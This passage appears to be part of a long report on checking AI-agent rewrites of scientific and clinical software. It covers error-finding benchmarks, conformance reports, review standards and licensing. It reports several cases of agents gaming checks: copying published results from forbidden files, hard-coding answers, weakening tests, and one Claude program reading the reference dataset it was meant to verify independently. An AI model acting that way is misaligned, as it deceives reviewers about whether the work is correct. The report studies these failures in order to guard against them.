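Agents have improved fastest, at least on published measures, at finding errors in research papers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduced CRED, a benchmark that measures an AI checker's *recall*, the share of planted errors it finds in papers that evaluate public policies. Early reasoning models had a recall of about 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six errors, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

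The 99% applies to papers with one planted error each. Recall falls when a paper contains several errors, and the checkers' confidence scores are too unreliable for deciding when a person can skip the review.

A checker could reach 100% recall by flagging every sentence and leaving people to dismiss the false alarms, so its *precision*, the share of reported errors that are real, also matters. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott assessed precision with an earlier model, Codex 5.5 high, so CRED gives no precision figure for the model that scored 99%. A different checker, described in *To Err Is Human* (2025), gives some idea of the false alarms to expect. Experts confirmed 263 of the 316 possible mistakes it reported in published AI papers, a precision of 83.2%.

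These figures are a poor guide to how well agents find errors in numerical code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) warns that a recall figure can't be applied to another setting without its false-positive rate and a description of how the task was set. On scientific code, the results changed with the deliverable the task specified.

In the same paper, a simple program that traced the numbers in a report back to their source files caught every inconsistency, but it couldn't detect a fabricated result that was wrong everywhere it appeared. Encouragingly, a language model flagged 23 of 25 such fabrications and correctly explained the fault in 21. Silent errors in ported software are also consistent, since the program and its output agree.

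But fabricated results may look suspicious to a careful reader, while many porting errors don't. For example, reading the rpart port line by line didn't reveal its wrong default. A checker that only reads would probably find a much smaller share of such faults than of errors planted in a paper.

False alarms may also be more common in statistical software because it has so many conventions. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an economist used Codex to try to refute mathematical claims, and some of its objections were only mismatches between conventions, which a person had to sort out. The economist also points out that a checker's failure to refute a claim doesn't prove it, especially if the checker and the agent that proposed the claim made the same mistake.

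### Rebuilding 48 studies without the code

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents work without a reference program, using 48 social-science papers whose results people had already reproduced with the original code. The agents received the data, a description of the methods and empty tables, and had to write Python programs to fill in the numbers. Most of the original programs were in Stata or R.

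The researchers hid the papers, code and results because agents in an early version of the experiment had often copied the results. They also searched the agents' logs for references to forbidden files and looked for programs with hard-coded answers.

One study tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 in several agent programs. For the three best combinations of model and program, over 85% of the coefficients had the same sign as the published ones, and over 70% fell within the published 95% confidence intervals. GPT-5.4 did best, but only in OpenCode, where it used far more text and cost more.

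A confidence interval is a loose standard for checking a rewrite. If the published coefficient is 0.50 and its standard error is 0.10, any value from about 0.30 to 0.70 counts as agreement. A conformance test would reject nearly all of those values. The result is better evidence that agents can recover a study's main findings than that they can reproduce its calculations.

GPT-5.4 compared the old and new code and attributed most mismatches to papers that left out steps or described them wrongly, and fewer to the agents' own mistakes. This diagnosis is itself an example of an agent explaining differences. If it is right, a more capable model would fix only some of the mismatches, because it would still lack the steps that the papers omit. The original program is therefore worth keeping even when a method has been published in detail.

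### Cheating on tests

An agent can also pass a test dishonestly, by storing the expected answers in the program or weakening the test. In the early version of Kohler and colleagues' experiment, agents similarly copied published results.

In their paper on ReCodeAgent, Ibrahimzada and colleagues cite a study of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, in which 21.8% to 33.0% of solutions passed generated tests but failed the benchmark's own tests. These figures show how often a pass can mislead, but they don't measure cheating, because an honest mistake can also pass a weak test.

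A model that rarely cheats can still accept a bad result. The agent that introduced the 0.27 in CLAX-PT didn't hide it and described it as part of the formula, so a count of cheating might not include it. Hidden tests with other parameters would be a better defence, because they can catch a tuned number whether or not the agent meant to cheat.

### Is human checking a passing need?

Some developers already leave most checking to agents. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. The team asks its agents for evidence from tests, including differential tests, which compare the outputs of two versions of a program. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott think reliable automated checking of policy research may soon be feasible at scale.

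None of the studies of translation or supervision used the newest models, so low pass rates in them don't show the limits of what agents can do now. MatchFixAgent's main results come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is several generations old. CRED's recall rose from 30% to 99% in about eighteen months. Newer models will probably find more bugs, write better tests and need less help explaining differences.

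Nguyen doubts that larger models alone will solve the problems that needed a physicist in CLAX-PT, because the agent checked whether the numbers matched but not whether the method made sense. That is a reasonable reading of one project, but it doesn't show that the limit will last. The agent answered correctly as soon as Nguyen asked where 0.27 came from. A harness could automatically prompt the agent to explain where every new constant came from, and a newer model might check this without being prompted.

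A stronger argument for keeping people involved is that a test can only measure agreement with a standard, and the standard may be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. An agent that scored perfectly on those tasks could be giving wrong answers. However, agents working under human supervision helped find the faults, which is also evidence that agents can check standards people have approved.

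The code and data don't always settle what counts as correct. A port of R's arima function can leave out the constant for differenced data, as R does, or include it and forecast trends better. Leaving it out suits someone who needs to reproduce old results, while including it suits someone making new forecasts. An agent can calculate how much the two forecasts differ, but unless someone tells it which user the port is for, it has to guess.

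## Review, release and responsibility for a rewrite

Somebody has to decide whether a rewrite is ready to release, but agents produce code much faster than people can read it. Moving MHCflurry to PyTorch changed nearly 10,000 lines. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 33 hours to read them once, and nearly 120 hours to read the 35,000 lines of the NICAM port.

Many reviewers are volunteers. *Navigating LLMs in Open Source* (Wasser, Brown and colleagues, 2025) says that easily generated code sometimes strains the volunteers at pyOpenSci, which reviews scientific Python packages. In *Generative AI policy for contributions to Biopython*, Peter Cock (2026) found that recent AI-generated changes to Biopython, a biology library, took more effort to review on average. He sometimes suspected that he was talking to a tool, which demoralised him.

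### Where to start

It makes sense to review the specification first, because a mistake there affects everything built on it. The specification should name the program and version the port must match, the functions and options it covers, and the conventions it follows. A statistician can spot a confusion between the mean and the constant more easily in a page of text than in 10,000 lines of Rust.

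Next, the reviewer examines the test harness by checking where the expected values came from, running the tests on the original program and on a deliberately broken port, and finding out whether the agent could edit the tolerances.

The reviewer then goes through the list of known differences, which may be empty only because nobody looked for any. Each entry needs a confirmed cause. An explanation such as "rounding" is a guess until somebody has compared the intermediate values.

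After that, the reviewer can read the code where the tests are weak. A coverage tool shows which lines the tests never ran. Other places to check closely are default settings, error handling, rarely used options, features that the original lacks, and constants that appear only in the port. A search for such constants would have found the 0.27 in CLAX-PT.

### Reading the code or comparing the outputs

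For RustQC, Ewels relied on comparing outputs. Reading the code would probably have added little, because he didn't know Rust and a comparison finds small numerical differences more reliably than a reader does. The tests can also be rerun whenever an agent edits the code, which would make an earlier reading out of date. *Why are we translating code to Rust?* (2026), a post from Henriksson's laboratory, Henlab, adds that "only AI likes to read code by AI", because such code is so verbose.

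The argument against this approach is that a comparison is only as good as its tests. Svb's developer found the agent's invalid tests by reading the code. Comparing outputs also can't reveal code that was copied without attribution or that nobody will be able to repair. In R-bloggers' *Ensuring & Showcasing the Statistical Correctness of your R Package*, Hugo Gruson (2023) says that automated tests would struggle to detect, for example, a poor random number generator in a program that runs in parallel. QIIME 2, a project that makes software for studying microbes, says in *Announcing a draft AI policy* that code from recent agents is often highly workable but still needs careful scrutiny by engineers.

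Comparing outputs suited RustQC because the original programs supplied the expected values. New features have no such reference, so a reviewer with ten hours should probably spend most of them on those features.

### A conformance report for one function

A *conformance report* records what a port's developers tested, in enough detail for somebody else to judge it and repeat it. Suppose an agent ports lm, R's function for linear regression, to Rust. A short report might look like this:

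| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | lm in R 4.5.1 on Linux, with the name and version of the linear-algebra library |
| Covered | Coefficients, standard errors and residual sum of squares for numeric predictors, with or without an intercept |
| Not covered | Weights, categorical predictors and missing values (the port stops with an error) |
| Inputs | NIST's Norris, Longley and Wampler-5 datasets, and 1,000 simulated datasets with their random seeds |
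| Tolerances | Relative difference of 10⁻¹⁰, except 10⁻⁵ for the Wampler-5 coefficients, which are ill-conditioned |
| Unresolved difference | When two predictors are identical, the port returns different coefficients from R |
| Rerun | One command that installs both versions, runs them and prints every difference |

The entry on weights describes what happens when a user requests them. A port that accepted weights but ignored them would be worse than one that stopped.

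The unresolved difference arises because many pairs of coefficients fit equally well. If x is entered twice in the earlier data, with x values of 1, 2 and 3 and y values of 3, 5 and 10, R gives the first copy a coefficient of 3.5 and marks the second as missing. The port might give each copy 1.75. The fitted values agree, so only users who read the coefficients will notice. The developers have to copy R's behaviour or warn users about the difference.

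A reviewer can also use the report to notice what is missing. It doesn't list R², the share of the variation in y that the model explains. When a model has no intercept, R calculates R² using the variation in y around zero instead of around the mean. For a line through the origin on these data, R reports 0.986, while a port that used the ordinary formula would report 0.926. Every test in the table could pass despite this error, so the reviewer should read the code for R² or ask for a test.

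Some projects already publish most of this information. FastQC is a Java program that checks the quality of raw sequencing data, and FastQC-Rust's *Keeping pace with upstream* describes how Ewels's Rust version stays consistent with it. The project records which Java version it follows and tests every change against stored Java output in 18 cases. The text files must match byte for byte. The only known differences are slight variations in the charts' fonts and edge smoothing.

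The R package behind *Package tests* keeps an unchanged copy of the original program and runs the old and new versions in separate R processes, so neither can accidentally call the other's functions.

Claims of equivalence are hard to interpret without a list of differences. In the post announcing rewrites.bio, Ewels describes RustQC's output as "near-identical" in one paragraph and "identical" in another.

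### rOpenSci's standards

rOpenSci, a community that reviews R packages, has written down what it expects of statistical software. Under rOpenSci's *Standards*, authors who reimplement an existing method should test it against earlier implementations, preferably fixed versions of them. They should also use standard datasets such as NIST's, and check that the software recovers known values from simulated data under several random seeds. Adding noise at the level of rounding error shouldn't meaningfully change the results. Other tests cover awkward inputs, including empty datasets and datasets with more columns than rows.

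rOpenSci's *Guide for Authors* also requires authors to mark every point in the software where they meet a standard. This helps reviewers find the evidence, but an agent can add the markers as easily as any other comment. A report from rOpenSci on the capybara package lists 68 of 116 standards. A count like that doesn't show whether the tests behind it have sensible tolerances.

rOpenSci added rules on AI in February 2026. Its *Software Review in the Era of AI* (2026) asks authors to describe how they used AI tools and to affirm that they have carefully reviewed everything the tools generated. Editors may also consider whether a package has had enough human input to be worth reviewing. rOpenSci doesn't want its volunteers to spend time validating code that the packages' authors haven't thought about.

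Read literally, this rule would exclude a project like RustQC, however well its outputs matched. The rule is still reasonable for a volunteer service, because otherwise reviewers would do work that the authors had skipped. But reviewers can't easily verify the authors' statement that they reviewed the code, while they can rerun the tests in a conformance report.

### The R Validation Hub

Drug companies have a similar problem with R packages, which anyone can publish. The R Validation Hub, a cross-industry group, suggests checking riskier packages more thoroughly. In *Developing a Risk-based Approach for Assessing R Package Accuracy*, Bargo, Manitz and colleagues describe four criteria: what the package is for, how well its developers maintain it, how many people use it and how thoroughly they have tested it. Packages that come with R count as low risk. Other statistical packages need more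 scrutiny than packages for handling data, because errors in complex algorithms are harder to see.

Bargo and colleagues advise against combining the measures into one score. They say an experienced statistician should judge a statistical package, and a similarly qualified colleague should review that judgement. Whatever the rating, they want tests for every statistical modelling function in the packages that users load directly. They accept comparisons with other software if both programs claim to use exactly the same method. *Trusting Your R Packages* (Etikala and Duran, 2026) presents a similar risk-based framework from the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center.

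Agents weaken some of these signals. A website, detailed documentation, frequent releases and hundreds of tests used to suggest a careful developer, but an agent can now produce them in a day or so. Widespread use is harder to imitate, but a new port doesn't have it yet. An agent-written port should therefore start with a high-risk rating, however tidy it looks.

The framework also has a gap for ports that users use only through another package. Bargo and colleagues would test such a port only through the package that calls it, so they would miss an error in any option those tests don't exercise.

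### Double programming in clinical trials

Clinical trials have long used a stricter check. One programmer writes a program to produce a dataset or table, and a second programmer writes another from the same specification without seeing the first program. They then compare the outputs and investigate every difference. This *double programming* takes a lot of work. *Eliminating QC Programming Duplication Through Claude AI-Assisted Independent Code Generation* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that quality-control programming takes 30% to 50% of all programming effort.

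Yan and Zhang note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for "appropriate controls" on data integrity in its guidance but doesn't prescribe double programming. The international clinical trial guideline ICH E6(R3) endorses risk-based quality management. The FDA's glossary, which Bargo and colleagues quote, defines validation as documented evidence that gives "a high degree of assurance" that a process consistently meets its specifications. The agency said in 2015 that it doesn't require any particular statistical software, but it wants companies to document the packages they use, including the version and build. A company could therefore replace the second programmer with an agent if it could show that the new process was reliable.

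### Claude as the second programmer

Yan and Zhang, who work at the drug company Merck, tried this with public data from an Alzheimer's trial. For each variable, Claude first wrote an outline of the source data, the logic and anything unclear in the specification. A person was to review the outlines before Claude wrote the programs. Yan and Zhang then compared the results with validated datasets from the trial:

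| Dataset | Records | Variables that matched fully | Lowest match for any variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 254 | 24 of 27 | 93.7% |
| Adverse events | 1,191 | 7 of 10 | 99.5% |
| Time to event | 254 | 6 of 6 | 100.0% |
| Laboratory results | 37,132 | 4 of 5 | 96.2% |
| Cognitive scores | 12,463 | 2 of 6 | 90.9% |

The work took about 84 minutes, including 46 minutes of human review. People familiar with the data estimated that doing it by hand would take three to five programmer-days.

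The average match was at least 97.1% for every dataset, but serious discrepancies remained. In the cognitive data, about 1,130 records had a different visit number from the reference, yet all 13 logical checks passed. One check tested whether each change in score equalled the current score minus the baseline, which can be true even if the visit is wrong.

Yan and Zhang attribute the mismatches to gaps in the specification that the outlines had flagged. This explanation doesn't fit the laboratory data, where the outline flagged nothing and one variable differed in about 1,400 records.

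One of Claude's programs also broke the separation that double programming depends on. The specification didn't define how small a trial site had to be for the analysis to group it with others, so the program read the reference dataset to derive the rule. An automatic code check caught this. Yan and Zhang say that access controls would prevent it in real use.

They also warn that if Claude writes both programs, both may contain the same misreading. Their experiment doesn't measure this risk, because it compared Claude's output with existing datasets, not with output from another Claude session. For now, the person who reads the outlines is the more independent check.

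### Moving trial code from SAS to R

Literal translation from SAS to R often goes wrong because SAS code relies on row order. Suppose a patient weighed 80 kg on 1 March and 78 kg on 8 March, but the file lists the later visit first. A SAS program sorts by date and takes the last record, which gives 78. If the R version leaves out the sort, it takes the last row of the file and returns 80.

In *Improving AI SAS-to-R Code Migration via an Intermediate Design Document Layer*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had a language model write a plain-language design document covering matters such as sorting and missing values. A person could correct the document, and the model then wrote the R code from it without using the SAS program.

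| Measure | Direct translation | Through a design document |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of code generation per file | 3 | 2 |
| Generated lines that people changed | 55.2% | 38.4% |
| Agreement with SAS output | 64.5% | 80.3% |

The design document helped, but about one value in five still differed from SAS, which is far too many for a trial. Zhang and Zhang don't say how many programs they tested. They also saw improvements when nobody had substantively changed the document, so the experiment is better evidence for writing a specification than for having a person review it.

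Another approach gives the language model a smaller role. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes PROVE, a system that checks the tables in clinical trial reports. A language model can help recognise differently worded rows that mean the same thing, but ordinary code makes the numerical decisions. Its tests used synthetic cancer-trial tables, so real reports with unusual layouts may be harder to check.

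### rewrites.bio and its critics

Bioinformatics has no equivalent of the FDA to set expectations for rewrites. Ewels published the rewrites.bio principles in April 2026, after he and other developers had used AI to rewrite several well-known tools within weeks. He wants developers to match the original's output, name the exact version they tested against and benchmark on real data. He advises them to implement a few features correctly rather than attempt them all, and to make unsupported features fail with an error that points users to the original. He also wants them to disclose their use of AI, keep the code open and commit to maintaining it. Ewels calls the principles a starting point for discussion.

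Maintenance is the hardest of these commitments to keep. Henlab points out that nobody funds it, that few people have the skills and that many of those people have to leave academia. If the original software behind each of the laboratory's 35 usable translations had two releases a year, the laboratory would have to recheck a translation about every five days.

Henlab answers that all code is temporary and that the old programs were already a burden. Translating the programs that its own analysis software depends on cut the download from 17 GB to 200 MB and removed the need for several packaging systems. That is a good reason for the laboratory to use its ports, but it doesn't settle who will fix them for other users in five years.

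Some developers object to AI-written contributions altogether. In the Biopython discussion, Andrew Dalke (2026) argued that the harms of these tools far outweigh their benefits, especially for a project where most contributors make one or two fixes and leave. Cock also quoted a post arguing that maintainers help newcomers less for their first change than for the chance that they will keep contributing. On this view, a maintainer gets much less for the same effort if an agent wrote the change and its sender never returns.

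A rewrite doesn't always need a new language. Jones Kelly (2025), in *A possibility for speeding up FASTA/FASTQ reading in BioPython*, thought the Biopython project was unlikely to want a Rust dependency and pointed out that C could give the same speedup.

### Credit and licences

A rewrite can take users, and therefore citations, from the people who invented the method. Ewels asks developers to credit the original authors in the documentation, in papers and in any reports the software produces. In *Credits*, Ewels tells researchers who use FastQC-Rust to cite the original project instead of the rewrite.

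Citing only the original software is generous, but readers then can't tell which program produced a paper's numbers. If someone later finds a fault in the port, they won't know which papers it affects. Researchers can cite the original for the method and also give the port's name and version.

Licences limit what a developer may do with a port. edgeR's licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), lets others adapt the code but requires them to share adaptations under the same terms. edgeR permits version 2 or any later version, and its Python port uses version 3. Repko (2026), a retired software engineer, believes that edgeR's authors are still the only copyright holders, because Claude and Codex generated the port, but the question is unsettled. The answer matters because every copyright holder has to agree before a project can change its licence.

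Repko also worries that a model may reproduce code from its training data without the attribution that the code's licence requires, and doubts that a tool exists to trace such code. Comparing outputs wouldn't reveal this problem.

A closed licence also restricts review. HelixForge's source code is proprietary, so academic users can run the program through a hosted service but can't read the parts that the tests cover poorly.

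### STAR and FastQC

STAR no longer had an active maintainer, so its users had little to lose from a replacement. rustar-aligner's developers kept STAR's permissive MIT licence, invited its author, Alexander Dobin, to advise them, and gave the port to scverse. nf-core tests the port in its pipelines. According to Li and colleagues, several more maintainers have since joined. The project no longer depends on one person, and its members have started to improve on STAR. For a human genome, a new way to build the index uses about a third of the memory and produces an identical index.

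Simon Andrews, who wrote FastQC, was still involved with it and did not want a Rust version to replace the official one. The rewrite was three times as fast on a 7.3 GB file, taking 3 minutes 13 seconds instead of 9 minutes 46 seconds. Ewels nevertheless set out to move its improvements into the Java program so that his own version would be unnecessary. *FastQC, rewritten in Rust*, the FastQC-Rust web page, says that visitors should probably use the official version. Ewels says in the field report that the Java code is now three times as fast too.

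The FastQC result suggests that much of the speed came from better code rather than from Rust. It also left users with one main program. A third arrangement is for the original author, if willing, to lead the rewrite. Felix Krueger did this with his own tool, Trim Galore, which became seven times as fast.

Rival versions make faults harder to find. Suppose a port has a fault that affects one user in a hundred. If 300 people use that port, there is a 95% chance that at least one will encounter it. If three ports share those users equally and each has its own such fault, the chance that anyone encounters a given port's fault falls to 63%. Li and colleagues fear that attention could be spread so thinly that no version is checked enough for real use.

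### Who fixes the next error

A port needs further work even if it matched the original exactly at release. When the original's maintainers fix a bug, the port still has it. FastQC-Rust checks nightly for new releases of the Java original and opens an issue when one appears, but a person has to decide what to do.

Users also need to know where to report a problem. They can start by running the same input through the version of the original named in the conformance report. If only the port gives the wrong answer, the port's maintainers should fix it and add the input to their tests. If both programs give the wrong answer, somebody should confirm the fault by hand and then tell the original's maintainers. Without a working copy of the original, users can't tell the two cases apart, so the port's maintainers should keep one available even after everyone has switched.
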